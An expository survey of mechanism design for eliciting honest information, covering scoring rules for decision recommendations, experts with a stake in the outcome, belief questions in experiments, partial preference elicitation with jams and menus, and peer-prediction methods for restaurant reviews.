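For a project with probability p of success, the consultant now expects 1 − p(1 − p) + p = 1 + p². This rises with p, so he wants her to fund the project most likely to succeed. A bonus of 0.5 would be too small, since he would expect 1 from a project that was certain to fail and 0.96 from one with a 0.4 chance of success.

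Apart from a constant, this is the payment Othman and Sandholm derived. It gives the consultant no reason to be careful about the rejected project, because any figure below 0.6 for B leads to the same choice and the same payment. They showed that no payment can fix this if the principal doesn't choose at random. The manager has little use for the figure, so she may as well ask only which project to fund and how likely it is to succeed. Chen and Kash extend the payment to projects with more than two possible outcomes. The manager pays 2rx − r², where r is the value the consultant expects from the recommended project and x is the value she gets.

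### What a recommendation can reveal

The manager might also like to know how risky the recommended project is. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that no payment can strictly reward honesty about the risk without distorting the recommendation. The only thing she can elicit about the outcome, apart from the recommendation, is the value the consultant expects her to get.

Suppose, for example, that project C will certainly make a profit of $1 million, while project D will make either nothing or $2 million, with equal probability. The manager cares only about the average profit, so she is indifferent between them. The consultant must be indifferent too. If he expected to be paid even slightly more for honestly recommending C, he would still recommend C when D was slightly better. His expected payment for honesty can therefore depend only on the average profit.

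Now suppose he recommends D but says that profits of $0, $1 million and $2 million are equally likely. This false description also has an average of $1 million, and it mixes the true descriptions of D and C with weights of 2/3 and 1/3. If it were true, he would expect the standard payment for an average of $1 million. That payment is also the weighted average of what the description would earn him if the truth were D and if it were C. Neither amount can exceed the standard payment, because he would then do better by lying. Both must therefore equal it, so he loses nothing by describing D falsely.

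The restriction doesn't apply to facts that the choice can't affect. If the manager will see the results of a market survey before she decides, she can pay the consultant separately for predicting them and let his recommendation depend on them.

Oesterheld and Conitzer describe every workable payment as a sale of shares in the principal's project. Suppose a share pays $1 if the funded project succeeds, and the price rises steadily as the consultant buys more, reaching $0.50 after one share and $1 after two. If he recommends A, he buys 1.2 shares, at which point the price reaches $0.60. He pays $0.36 in total and expects to receive $0.72 on average. If he recommends B, he buys only 0.2 shares and expects to gain one cent. The manager can infer his estimate from the number of shares he buys, and owning them makes him want the better project. This is equivalent to the payment 2rx − r², with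 2r shares sold for r². If the manager gave him a fixed number of shares instead, she would get an honest recommendation but not his estimate.

The same reasoning limits how she can pay several experts. She can't let any of them sell shares short, because an expert who profits from failure has a reason to recommend a bad project. She also can't pay experts according to how much each one changes her mind, as Hanson's market does. Two experts whose evidence implies the same expected value for the best project must expect the same payment, even if one persuaded her to switch from B to A and the other only agreed with her. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest giving more shares to experts whose information she would have paid more for in advance. These limits apply when an expert's information could still change her choice. If another expert's information has already determined the choice, she can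 safely pay for a forecast of the whole range of outcomes.

### Experts who care about the decision

So far, the consultant has cared about the choice only because it affects his payment. In *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2012), Boutilier considers experts who also have a direct interest in the choice, such as a division head whose influence will grow if the company develops a new product.

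Suppose the farmer hires rain covers whenever the forecaster reports a chance of rain of 0.6 or more, and the forecaster's brother rents them out. The forecaster values this business at 0.1, in the same units as his quadratic score. If he believes the chance of rain is 0.5, his expected score is 0.75 when he reports honestly. Reporting 0.6 lowers it to 0.74 but gains him 0.1 from the rental. He would also report 0.6 if he held any other belief between about 0.28 and 0.6.

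The farmer can restore the forecaster's incentive to be honest by paying him 0.1 less whenever his report leads her to hire the covers. His payment plus his private benefit then equals the ordinary quadratic score. Boutilier proves that every suitable payment is a proper score for the forecast minus whatever the agent gains from the decision his report brings about. The forecaster doesn't need to know the farmer's threshold in advance, provided he can check afterwards what she decided. The farmer sees whether it rains whether or not she hires the covers, so she doesn't have the manager's problem of an unobserved project.

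The farmer does have to know how much the forecaster gains. If her estimate is wrong by up to 0.02, a forecaster whose belief is within about 0.14 of the threshold may still lie. Boutilier shows how to limit the harm by choosing a score that penalizes errors more heavily near the points where the decision changes. If the score penalizes errors around 0.6 ten times as heavily, the range shrinks to about 0.04 on each side. A lie in that range also does the farmer little harm, because she is almost indifferent about the covers there.

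### When the agent makes the choice

Researchers often ask people about their own choices. Suppose a researcher gives a student a multiple-choice question and pays him $1 for the right answer. She then asks how likely his answer is to be right and pays up to $2 according to the quadratic score. He believes that three of the answers have probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and is sure that the fourth is wrong. If he picks the most likely answer and reports 0.4, he expects $0.40 for the answer and $1.52 for the report, or $1.92 in total. If he picks the fourth and reports that it has no chance of being right, he gets $2 for certain.

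The $1 prize works like the manager's bonus for a successful project, but it is too small to make the student give his best answer. If the score were worth at most $1, he would do better to give that answer. Pęski and Stewart note that Clark and Friesen kept the payment for beliefs relatively small in a 2009 experiment to reduce such distortions. For some questions, though, any payment distorts the choice, however small it is.

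Pęski and Stewart call a question incentivizable if some payment makes the honest answer strictly best and leaves the set of best choices the same as it was without the question, whatever the agent believes. The researcher can then truthfully tell the student that he will earn most by giving the answer he thinks best and reporting his belief honestly. She could instead keep the question secret until he has chosen, but this is unlikely to work in an experiment that repeats the task. Pęski and Stewart also consider a design misleading if it relies on students believing that they can treat the task in isolation.

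### The Becker-DeGroot-Marschak method

Pęski and Stewart base their payment on a method named after Becker, DeGroot and Marschak. The student reports a probability r that his answer is right. The researcher then draws a number z between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. If z is no higher than r, the student wins a prize if his answer is right. If z is higher, he wins the same prize with probability z, whatever his answer was.

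Suppose he believes his answer has a 0.4 chance of being right. If he reports 0.6, the exaggeration matters only when z falls between 0.4 and 0.6. He then gets the 0.4 chance from his answer instead of the better chance z. If he reports 0.2 and z falls between 0.2 and 0.4, he gives up his 0.4 chance for a worse one.

If q is his true belief, an honest report wins the prize with probability (1 + q²)/2. The table compares this with the quadratic score.

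| Belief that the answer is right | Expected quadratic score | Chance of the prize |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.4 | 0.76 | 0.58 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.625 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The quadratic score is as high for an answer that is certainly wrong as for one that is certainly right, but the chance of the prize always rises with q. The student therefore wants to give the answer he thinks is most likely, which is also what the original task rewards. The method pays exactly half of the quadratic score with the success bonus, so it gives the student the same incentives the consultant had. Because it pays in chances of a fixed prize, his attitude to risk doesn't matter. Pęski and Stewart also assume that the researcher pays at random for either the task or the report, so the student can't use one to insure himself against the other.

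### Alignment

The method works here because the chance of being right is also what the student tries to maximise in the task. Pęski and Stewart generalise this to a condition they call alignment. Let u(a, θ) be what the agent earns in the task if he chooses a and the truth turns out to be θ. The researcher asks for the expected value of some quantity X(a, θ). The question is aligned with the task if

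X(a, θ) = γ(a)[u(a, θ) + d(θ)] + κ(a),

where γ(a) is never zero. The researcher can undo γ and κ, since she knows which choice the agent made. The remaining term d depends only on the truth, so the agent can't affect it by choosing differently. If she applies the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak method to u + d, he can raise his expected payment only by choosing what earns most in the task. A question that doesn't depend on the choice at all, such as the chance of rain, also counts as aligned.

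Aligned questions are incentivizable in every task. The simplest is "How much do you expect to earn?" Another is "How much would you pay to exchange your choice for the one that turns out to be best?" The answer is the expected regret, which is the average gap between what the best choice would earn and what the agent's own choice earns. The best possible earnings depend only on the truth, so they are part of d.

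The conversion matters if some answers pay more than others. Suppose one answer would pay $10 and has a 0.3 chance of being right, while another would pay $4 and has a 0.6 chance. The student should choose the first, which earns $3 on average instead of $2.40. If the researcher applied the method to his chance of being right, it would push him toward the second. She can still ask for that chance, but she must multiply it by the prize to get his expected earnings and apply the method to those.

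### Why "How likely is your choice to be best?" can fail

Suppose the student has to guess a number from 1 to 4. He earns $1 if he is exactly right and 50 cents if he is one away. The researcher wants to know how likely his guess is to be exactly right. Under each of the two beliefs below, guesses of 1 and 2 earn the same amount on average, and the other guesses earn less.

| Probabilities of 1, 2, 3 and 4 | Expected earnings from either guess | Chance that 1 is exactly right | Chance that 2 is exactly right |
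|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.2, 0.3, 0 | $0.60 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0 | $0.75 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Under the first belief, applying the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak method to the chance of being exactly right would make the agent strictly prefer 1. He would still prefer 1 after a small change in his belief made 2 the better guess.

No other payment works either. If the student guesses 1, the honest answer is 0.5 under both beliefs and every mixture of them, so his best expected total payment follows a straight line from one belief to the other. He must be able to expect the same total by guessing 2. Halfway between the beliefs, the honest answer after a guess of 2 is 0.35, and the expected payment for that answer also follows a straight line. This line touches the first at the halfway point and can't rise above it at either end, so the two lines must coincide. "0.35" therefore pays as much as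 the honest "0.2" under the first belief, and the student has no strict reason to be honest.

If the researcher instead asks how much he expects to earn, his honest answer is the same whichever guess he makes, so she can pay for it without favouring either guess.

This argument applies wherever two choices can tie. Pęski and Stewart call two choices adjacent if, under some belief, both are best and no other choice is. They prove that an incentivizable question must be aligned with the task on every adjacent pair. They draw these pairs as an adjacency graph, with a point for each choice and a line between adjacent choices, so each line represents a condition the question must meet. The conditions matter little when there are only two or three possible truths, but the researcher could then ask for the agent's whole belief with one or two numbers.

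### Three kinds of task

When a task's adjacency graph is a tree, meaning it has no closed loops, alignment on each adjacent pair is sufficient as well as necessary, and the researcher can use a different d for each pair. For example, suppose a student must guess a percentage in steps of ten and loses money in proportion to his squared error. Only neighbouring guesses can tie for best, so the graph is a single line.

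Even this rules out a question from Enke and Graeber's work on cognitive uncertainty, people's doubts about whether they have chosen well. They asked subjects how likely their guess was to be within some distance of the truth. Moving the student's guess one step has a different effect on his earnings for every possible truth, but the question only separates truths inside the chosen distance from those outside it. A combination of the questions for two neighbouring guesses takes at most four values, too few to match the effect on earnings when there are eleven possible truths. Enke and Graeber didn't pay for the answers, so their subjects had no financial reason to distort their guesses. Pęski and Stewart's result means that paying for the answers would have given them one.

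In an ordinary multiple-choice question, any two answers can tie, so every pair of points on the graph is joined. Pęski and Stewart prove that if there are at least four choices and their payoffs are sufficiently independent, only questions aligned over the whole set of choices are incentivizable. This is because the graph contains closed loops, and a researcher who adjusts a question to suit one pair after another around a loop must arrive back at the question she started with. For example, "How likely is your answer to be right?" is incentivizable if only the right answer earns anything, but not if near misses earn half as much.

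A test with several multiple-choice questions is a third kind of task. Two completed tests are adjacent only if they differ in one answer. If the test has at least three questions, earnings add up across them, and the payoffs meet some further conditions, the researcher can ask about any weighted sum of the earnings from each question, even one with negative weights. For example, she can ask what score the student expects, or how much better he expects to do in the second half than in the first.

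A student could raise his expected payment for the question about improvement by deliberately doing badly in the first half of the test, so the researcher has to keep the prize for that question small enough relative to the pay for the test. Suppose a ten-question test pays $1 per right answer, the prize is $10, and the researcher pays for one or the other with equal probability. She rescales the improvement to lie between 0 and 1, so each extra mark of improvement adds 0.1. If a student who expects no improvement deliberately missed a first-half question that he is 90% sure of, his expected payment for the question about improvement would rise by 49 cents, but his expected earnings from the test would fall by 90 cents. If the prize were much larger, he would gain overall by missing the question.

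The researcher can't ask the student for the chance that his score will reach some threshold without risking a change in his answers. Pęski and Stewart imagine a test in which the same question appears four times, with the same four possible answers. Suppose the student gives those answers probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Repeating the most likely answer gives him an expected score of 1.6 but only a 0.4 chance of getting anything right. Giving each answer once guarantees a score of exactly 1. If each right answer pays $1 and the researcher uses the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak method, with a $2 prize, to elicit his chance of scoring at least 1, he expects $2.76 from repeating the most likely answer and $3 from giving each answer once.

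Many experiments have paid subjects to answer such questions. In a well-known study of gender and competition, Niederle and Vesterlund gave a bonus to subjects who correctly guessed their rank in a group of four. In one treatment, only the best performer was paid for the main task, so someone with little hope of winning could do badly on purpose, guess that she was last and collect the bonus. Pęski and Stewart conclude that most such experiments give subjects an incentive to distort their choices. This conclusion doesn't establish how many subjects noticed the incentive.

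Their results assume that the researcher knows what each choice earns and can observe both the choice and the truth, which is easier in a laboratory than in the field. They also cover only questions about expected values, so a researcher who wants a median would need a separate analysis.

### Asking about the choices not made

Chen, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *How to Ask for Belief Statistics Without Distortion?*, propose that a researcher who can ask several questions should ask the same question about every choice the agent could have made. Under their Counterfactual Scoring Rule, she subtracts the sum of the squared errors in all his answers from what he earns in the task. Since she scores the same list of questions whatever he chose, he can't make the list easier by choosing differently.

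For example, suppose a subject has solved some problems and must choose between a fixed rate for each solution and a tournament that pays only the best performer. The researcher wants to know how likely he thinks he is to earn at least $10. If she asks only about the scheme he chose, he may prefer the tournament because he is sure he would lose it. She can instead ask how likely he would be to earn $10 under each scheme. This requires two answers rather than his beliefs about every combination of scores in the group. But she must be able to work out what he would have earned under the other scheme, so the method can't help the manager, who never sees how the rejected project would have turned out.

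If there are many possible choices, the researcher may not have to ask about all of them. Suppose the answers to a multiple-choice question are the numbers 1 to 5, only the exact answer earns a prize, and she wants to know the squared distance the student expects between his answer and the truth. Pęski and Stewart's result for multiple-choice questions rules this out as a single question. But if he has answered a, the expected squared distance is

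a² − 2a × (his mean for the truth) + (his mean for the truth squared).

She can therefore ask for the two means, neither of which depends on his answer, and calculate the rest. Chen and colleagues show that this method needs at most as many questions as there are choices, and often needs far fewer because the answers about some choices can be computed from the answers about others.

They also consider a researcher limited to a fixed list of questions. It is enough that, for each choice, she can convert the answers by a reversible linear calculation into answers to questions that are aligned with the task, even if the original questions aren't all aligned. Under further conditions on the task, this is also necessary for the incentives to survive small differences in how the agent interprets the questions. For a single question, requiring this robustness rules out all but aligned questions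 in many tasks where not every pair of choices can tie, provided the adjacency graph stays connected when any one choice is removed.

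## Can preferences be elicited only in part?

A shopkeeper wants to know how a customer ranks three jams: apricot, blackberry and cherry. There are six possible rankings, and ABC means apricot first and cherry last. She pays him in jam, so he cares about his answer only because it affects which jar he gets. Azrieli, Chambers and Healy (2021), in *Constrained preference elicitation*, ask what a principal like her can learn about a ranking without learning the rest of it. A partial question divides the possible rankings into groups, just as an information partition divides beliefs. New York City's high-school match asks for partial rankings, since students list only 12 of the hundreds of schools.

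The shopkeeper doesn't know how strongly the customer prefers one jam to another, so honesty must be best for everyone with the same ranking. For every jam on the list, the customer's chance of getting that jam or one he likes better must be at least as high after the truth as after any lie, and for at least one jam it must be higher. Azrieli and colleagues also assume that the customer is never indifferent between two jams.

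She can elicit his favourite by giving him the jar he names. But she can't elicit the answer to "Is apricot your favourite, yes or no?" Suppose "yes" earns a jar of apricot and "no" earns blackberry or cherry on the toss of a coin. A customer who ranks blackberry first, apricot second and cherry last may say "yes" to avoid the risk of getting cherry. No other payment works either, and the reason for this also rules out eliciting which jam he ranks in the middle.

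### Why the middle one fails

Suppose the numbers below measure how much three customers enjoy each jam.

| Customer | Apricot | Blackberry | Cherry | Middle jam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 10 | 9 | 0 | Blackberry |
| Bob | 1 | 9 | 10 | Blackberry |
| Carol | 5.5 | 9 | 5 | Apricot |

Carol's numbers are the averages of Ann's and Bob's, so her expected enjoyment of any lottery is the average of theirs. If the answer "blackberry" is strictly best for both Ann and Bob, it is strictly best for Carol too, even though her middle jam is apricot.

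The yes-or-no question fails in the same way. One customer might value apricot at 9 and the other two jams at 10 and 0, and another might value apricot at 9 and the others at 0 and 10. Both should say that apricot isn't their favourite, but a customer with the average of their values, 9 for apricot and 5 for each of the others, should say that it is.

This is the convexity test for beliefs with the roles of probabilities and values exchanged. A forecaster's secret is a list of probabilities, and the farmer chooses what to pay for each outcome. The customer's secret is a list of values, and the shopkeeper chooses the probability of each prize. In both problems, the agent multiplies each probability by the matching payment or value and maximises the total. Rescaling the customer's values to add up to one doesn't change which lottery he prefers, so Ann's become 10/19, 9/19 and 0, which could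 also be a belief about three outcomes. Her middle jam then corresponds to the second most likely outcome, which the farmer couldn't elicit either. *Coarse Preference Elicitation* (Azrieli, Chambers and Healy, 2019), an earlier draft of the same work, calls the two problems mathematically identical, except that values that produce the same ranking of prizes must fall in the same group. The boundaries between groups can therefore lie only where two jams tie.

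Under this restriction, the only workable question with two answers is "Which of these two items do you prefer?" Both groups must be convex, so a single flat boundary must separate them, and the only flat boundaries available are ties between two items. A researcher testing whether someone's preferences satisfy some axiom of rational choice would like to learn only "yes" or "no", but for most axioms she has to ask for more information.

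### The least liked jam

The shopkeeper can ask the customer which of three jams he likes least if he trusts her to toss a fair coin. She then gives him one of the other two, each with probability one half. If he names a different jam, he trades a one-half chance of getting it for a one-half chance of getting his least favourite. With m jams, she gives him each of the jams he didn't name with probability 1/(m − 1).

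He has to believe that the probabilities are exactly equal. Suppose he ranks the jams CAB and values cherry at 10, apricot at 1 and blackberry at 0. If he honestly names blackberry, heads gets him apricot and tails gets him cherry. If he names apricot, heads gets him cherry and tails gets him blackberry. With a fair coin he expects 5.5 from the truth and 5 from the lie. But if he suspects that heads comes up 60% of the time, he expects 4.6 from the truth and 6 from the lie.

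She could remove this particular temptation by putting cherry on tails after both answers. But each jam is a possible prize after two of the three answers, and she can't keep every jam on the same side of the coin both times. Whichever sides she chooses, some customer with doubts about the coin could gain by lying.

### Questions that amount to choices from menus

Azrieli and colleagues found which questions work when the principal can't rely on the agent to accept her odds. She needs a list of menus, each containing some of the items. The agent names his favourite from each menu, she draws one menu at random, and he gets what he chose from it. A partial question works if and only if its answers divide the possible rankings into the same groups as the choices from some list of menus do.

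If there is such a list, the agent does best to answer honestly. A false choice from one menu gets her a worse item if she draws that menu and makes no difference if she draws another. Any two answers to the question differ in at least one choice, so every lie could get her a worse item, whatever she thinks the odds of drawing each menu are.

The converse starts from any payment that works. The item the agent receives depends on his answer and on a random draw, such as a coin toss. The items he could get on heads by varying his answer form a menu. Since he may think heads almost certain, the truth must get him at least as good an item on heads as any lie would, so an honest agent always receives his favourite item from the heads menu. The same is true of tails, and of every outcome when the draw has more than two.

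Take two people with different rankings. If they belong to the same group, they give the same answer and receive the same items, so they have the same favourite from every menu. Conversely, if they have the same favourite from every menu, they receive the same items on every draw when they answer honestly. They must then belong to the same group, because otherwise either could give the other's answer without losing anything, and honesty would not be strictly best. The groups are therefore exactly those that the menus produce.

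No suitable list exists for the least liked jam. A menu of apricot and cherry, for example, separates ACB from CAB, although both put blackberry last. Every other menu with at least two jams also separates some pair of rankings with the same jam in last place.

The principal can always elicit the whole ranking by offering every pair of items, so asking for less is sometimes harder than asking for everything. Some questions, such as "What do you rank third?", treat all items alike. Azrieli and colleagues also count how many questions of this type are workable. If the agent doesn't trust the odds, the principal can only ask for his top few items in order. With ten items, this gives ten questions, including the one that asks for nothing. If he does trust the odds, she can cut the ranking into sections anywhere and ask which items are in each section, but not their order. That gives 512 questions.

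An ordered list of twelve schools is one of the questions that need no trusted odds. A principal who could assign places freely would remove eleven schools at random and give the student whichever remaining school he ranked highest. At least one of his twelve would always remain. The real match doesn't assign places this way.

### No smallest extra disclosure

Suppose the shopkeeper asks, "Do you prefer blackberry to cherry?" and, only if the customer says no, "Is your favourite apricot or cherry?" These questions divide the rankings into three groups: ABC, BAC and BCA; ACB alone; and CAB and CBA. Each group is convex, but no payment can elicit honest answers, even if the customer trusts the odds.

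This follows from comparing rankings that differ only in the order of two neighbouring jams. ACB and CAB differ only in whether apricot or cherry comes first. For customers to do best by answering honestly, the answer "apricot" must give a higher chance of apricot than the answer "cherry" does. CBA and BCA differ only in the order of cherry and blackberry. Customers with these rankings might care very little about that order but a great deal about apricot, so their two honest answers must give the same chance of apricot. The same applies to ABC and ACB. All three answers must therefore give the same chance of apricot, which contradicts the first comparison.

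The shopkeeper has to learn something extra, and she can keep it to a minimum in two ways. In the table, slashes separate the groups she can tell apart.

| What she asks | Groups of rankings |
|---|---|
| The original question | ABC, BAC, BCA / ACB / CAB, CBA |
| Favourite of all three; blackberry or cherry | ABC / BAC, BCA / ACB / CAB, CBA |
| Apricot or cherry; blackberry or cherry | ABC, BAC / BCA / ACB / CAB, CBA |

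Both lists of menus answer her original question. With the first, she also learns whether a customer who prefers blackberry to cherry likes apricot best. With the second, she also learns whether he prefers apricot to cherry. A question that revealed no more than each list does could not distinguish ABC from BAC, because the second list doesn't, or BAC from BCA, because the first doesn't. It would then be the original question, which doesn't work. No single substitute is therefore the least revealing. A customer who minded disclosing his favourite would want the second list, and one who minded disclosing how he ranks apricot against cherry would want the first.

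Azrieli and colleagues prove that every question that works without trusted odds has a unique shortest list of menus, and they suggest the length of that list as a measure of how much the question reveals. This measure plays a role like that of elicitation complexity for beliefs, but it doesn't settle the choice between the two substitutes here, because both need two menus.

We also don't have a complete account of what trusted odds make possible. Azrieli and colleagues turn the argument about apricot into a general test. When neighbouring groups form a loop, any item that moves down the ranking at one step must move up at another. Every workable question passes this test, but they don't know whether passing is enough to make a question workable.

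### Several agents who report ranges

Suppose several customers must all receive the same jam. The shopkeeper can still elicit a partial answer from each, provided she could elicit that answer if the customer were alone. She picks one customer at random and gives everyone the jam that his payment rule produces. Each customer has some chance of being picked, so each does best to be honest whatever the others say. The jam may suit only the customer picked, but this is acceptable if the shopkeeper only wants information.

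Hyafil and Boutilier (2007), in *Mechanism Design with Partial Revelation*, consider a principal who also wants to choose a good outcome. Suppose a town must put its market at one of three sites, and each resident reports a range for what each site is worth to them. (Values are in thousands of dollars.)

| Site | Ann's range | Bob's range | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riverside | 40–60 | 10–20 | 50–80 |
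| Hill | 20–25 | 45–50 | 65–75 |
| Station | 10–30 | 10–25 | 20–55 |

Economists call honesty a dominant strategy if it is best for each agent whatever the others report. Kevin Roberts studied rules where agents can pay and receive money, any of at least three outcomes might be chosen, and agents might value those outcomes in any way. He proved that honesty can be a dominant strategy under such a rule only if the rule picks the outcome with the highest weighted sum of values, possibly after adding a fixed bonus to some outcomes. If both Ann's and Bob's values count, the town needs their exact figures, because a small change in either can change the choice between Riverside and Hill, and a finite set of ranges hides such changes. The town could use ranges if it let Ann choose from a fixed price list, but it would then be ignoring Bob's values.

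Hyafil and Boutilier show that the problem remains under a weaker requirement, Bayes-Nash implementation. This requires honesty to be best only on average, given each agent's beliefs about the others and assuming the others are honest. They therefore accept mechanisms in which an agent may gain by lying, but only up to a known limit. Their algorithm divides the possible values into ranges one split at a time, choosing each split to reduce both the possible gain from lying and the loss from choosing a poor outcome. It guarantees a worst-case limit on each.

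The market example shows how such a limit can arise. An earlier paper, Hyafil and Boutilier's *Regret-Based Incremental Partial Revelation Mechanisms*, studies using minimax regret to choose the outcome. For each site, the town calculates how much better another site could be, given the ranges. Riverside could fall short by 75 − 50 = 25, Hill by 80 − 65 = 15 and Station by 80 − 20 = 60, so the town chooses Hill, which is at most $15,000 worse than the best site.

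Suppose the town also pays each resident the middle of the other's reported range for the chosen site, minus an amount that the resident can't affect. Before that subtraction, Ann's total is her own true value plus a value for Bob that lies within his range. No such total for another site can exceed Hill's by more than 15, so she can't gain more than that by lying. The most she can actually gain is 7.5, when Riverside is worth 60 to her and Hill is worth 20. Narrower ranges would usually lower the limit, but the residents would have to work out and reveal more. How honest people would be depends on whether they can find a profitable lie and think it worth the trouble, which the guarantee doesn't cover.

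### Why coarse bids can work in an auction

Exact honesty is possible with ranges when a single item is for sale, because bidders then care only about whether they get it and what they pay. *A Study of Limited-Precision, Incremental Elicitation in Auctions* (Kress and Boutilier, 2004) describes an auction with a short list of permitted bids, say $25, $50, $75 and $100. A sole highest bidder gets the item and pays the second-highest bid. If several bidders tie for highest, the seller picks one at random and offers that bidder the item at the tied price. If that bidder refuses, nobody gets it.

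Each bidder does best to bid the lowest price that is at least her value. Suppose the item is worth $60 to Ann, so she bids $75. If the highest rival bid is $50 or less, she wins and makes a profit. If a rival also bids $75, she can refuse the offer and lose nothing. If she had bid $100 against that rival, she would have won and paid $75, a loss of $15. If she had bid $50 against a rival who also bid $50, she would have got the item only half the time instead of always.

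The seller learns only that Ann's value is between $50 and $75. The drawback of using ranges is that the item stays unsold when two bidders tie for highest in the same range, since each values it at less than the offer. Kress and Boutilier report a result by Blumrosen and Nisan for a related auction, which breaks ties by a fixed order of bidders. With k permitted bids and a fixed number of bidders, the best auction of that kind loses at most an amount proportional to 1/k², compared with one that allows exact bids. Doubling the number of permitted bids therefore cuts the bound to a quarter.

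### Staged questions with binding answers

In the question about the wet weekend, asking in stages gave the forecaster a reason to lie. *Persuading a Credible Agent* (Gan, Ghosh and Teh, 2024) studies a case in which the principal can benefit from asking in stages. The principal knows something the agent would like to know, and the agent's answers bind him. If he claims to have certain preferences, he must afterwards act as someone with those preferences would, given what he has learnt by then. A contract might force him to, or he might want to protect his reputation.

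One of their examples fits a seed merchant who knows whether the season will be wet or dry. A grower thinks the two equally likely. For each kind of season, he can plant an ordinary seed or the merchant's own brand. She earns 1 if he plants her brand for the right season and 0 otherwise. If he knew the season, he would earn 1 from the ordinary seed for that season and 0 from her brand for that season. If he plants without knowing, he expects a loss from every seed.

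The grower does best with ordinary seed, but he could claim to be a type that always does best with the merchant's wet-season brand or one that always does best with her dry-season brand. The merchant first asks only whether he is an ordinary-seed grower. If he says yes, she tells him nothing. If he says no, she reveals the season and then asks which of the other two types he is. He says no, because he would then earn 0, whereas saying yes would give him an expected loss. Once he knows the season, he claims to be the type that does best with that season's brand and plants it. She earns 1 in both seasons.

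She can't be sure of earning 1 if she asks for his exact type in one step. If she asks before he knows the season and he claims to be a wet-season grower, he must plant her wet-season seed even if the season turns out dry. If she asks after he knows it, he tells the truth and plants ordinary seed. If she splits the question, she can rule out ordinary seed before she reveals the season and settle the rest afterwards.

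The merchant gains from a false answer, even though it doesn't tell her the grower's type. Staging helps her because it commits him to an action. Gan and colleagues show that if answers aren't binding, the principal gains nothing by adding stages to a mechanism that asks for the agent's type and then gives him information.

When answers bind but every binding question must ask for the agent's exact type, the principal never needs more than four stages. The agent makes a non-binding choice of how to proceed, the principal gives him some information, he states a type, and she gives him more information. A computer can find the best mechanism of this form in polynomial time. But if the principal must ask for the type before giving any information, finding even an approximately best mechanism is NP-hard, again by a reduction from the Independent Set problem.

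With partial binding questions, no fixed number of stages is always enough. Gan and colleagues extend the idea to n equally likely states, or here, n kinds of season. The merchant first reveals whether the season is the first kind. If it isn't, the grower must deny being the type that goes with that kind before she reveals whether the season is the second kind, and so on. If she named the season too early, he could still claim a type he hadn't yet denied and plant ordinary seed. In their example, every best mechanism has a number of stages that grows in proportion to n.

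## Can honest answers be had when nothing can be checked?

The editor of a restaurant guide wants to know whether diners had good meals. She will never observe anything that could test their answers, as the farmer could, and she has no prize like the shopkeeper's, whose value to a diner depends on the honest answer. But she can base each diner's payment on how his answer compares with another diner's, as the website did with its product reviews. Economists call this peer prediction.

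It works because a diner learns something about other people's meals from his own. Suppose each diner starts as if he had heard of three good meals at the restaurant and one bad one, so he gives any other diner a 75% chance of a good meal. If his own meal is good, his count becomes four good and one bad, and he raises the chance to 80%. If it is bad, his count becomes three good and two bad, and he lowers the chance to 60%.

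Paying $1 for matching answers isn't enough to get honest ones. If the other diners are honest, a diner who had a bad meal expects to earn 40 cents by saying "bad" and 60 cents by saying "good".

If the editor knows the diners' beliefs, she can use a scoring rule instead. She treats "good" as a forecast that another diner will say "good" with probability 0.8, and "bad" as a forecast of 0.6. She then uses the quadratic score to compare the forecast with what the other diner says.

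| Answer | Payment if the other says "good" | Payment if the other says "bad" | Expected after a good meal | Expected after a bad meal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Good" | 0.96 | 0.36 | 0.84 | 0.72 |
| "Bad" | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.76 |

*Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) introduced this method and proved that each diner does best to be honest if the others are. This guarantee is weaker than the farmer's. If everyone else says "good" whatever they ate, a diner who had a bad meal gets 0.96 for saying "good" too and only 0.84 for telling the truth.

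### Why one question is not enough

A mechanism is minimal if it asks only for the answer the principal wants. The editor's mechanism is minimal, but she needs to know what the diners believe. Comparing product reviews failed when the website didn't know the buyers' starting beliefs and those beliefs might differ. Radanovic and Faltings (2013) prove in *A Robust Bayesian Truth Serum for Non-Binary Signals* that no minimal mechanism for a single question works for all beliefs, even if all the agents start from the same beliefs.

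Suppose the restaurant might instead have a bad reputation, so that diners begin as if they had heard of one good meal and three bad ones. They would then put the chance of another diner's meal being good at 0.4 after a good meal and 0.2 after a bad one. Let a be how much more the editor pays for "good" than for "bad" when the other diner says "good", and let b be the same difference when the other diner says "bad". Honesty requires all of the following:

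| Reputation | After a good meal | After a bad meal |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.8a + 0.2b > 0 | 0.6a + 0.4b < 0 |
| Bad | 0.4a + 0.6b > 0 | 0.2a + 0.8b < 0 |

The inequalities 0.8a + 0.2b > 0 and 0.2a + 0.8b < 0 imply that a is larger than b. But 0.4a + 0.6b > 0 and 0.6a + 0.4b < 0 imply that b is larger than a. So an editor who doesn't know the reputation can't choose payments that work in both cases. Basing the payment on several other diners' answers doesn't help.

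Paying for matching answers would be enough to get honest ones if every agent thought his own observation was also the most likely one for others to have made. This is plausible when people in the same restaurant count the customers, but not when a diner has had an unusually bad meal.

### Asking what others will say

In *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, Prelec (2004) solves the problem by asking each person for an answer and a prediction of how others will answer. The highest scores go to answers that are more common than the group predicted, even if they aren't the most common.

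A diner who had a bad meal expects 40% of the others to say "bad". He also expects the 60% who had good meals to predict that only 20% will say "bad", and the rest to predict 40%, so the average prediction is 28%. He therefore expects "bad" to be more common than predicted and "good" to be less common, at 60% compared with an average prediction of 72%. He does best by saying "bad" even though he thinks he is in the minority, and the editor doesn't need to know any of these numbers.

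The Bayesian truth serum needs a large group, and how large depends on beliefs the principal doesn't know, as Witkowski and Parkes (2012) point out in *A Robust Bayesian Truth Serum for Small Populations*. Their version works for questions with two answers and any group of at least three people.

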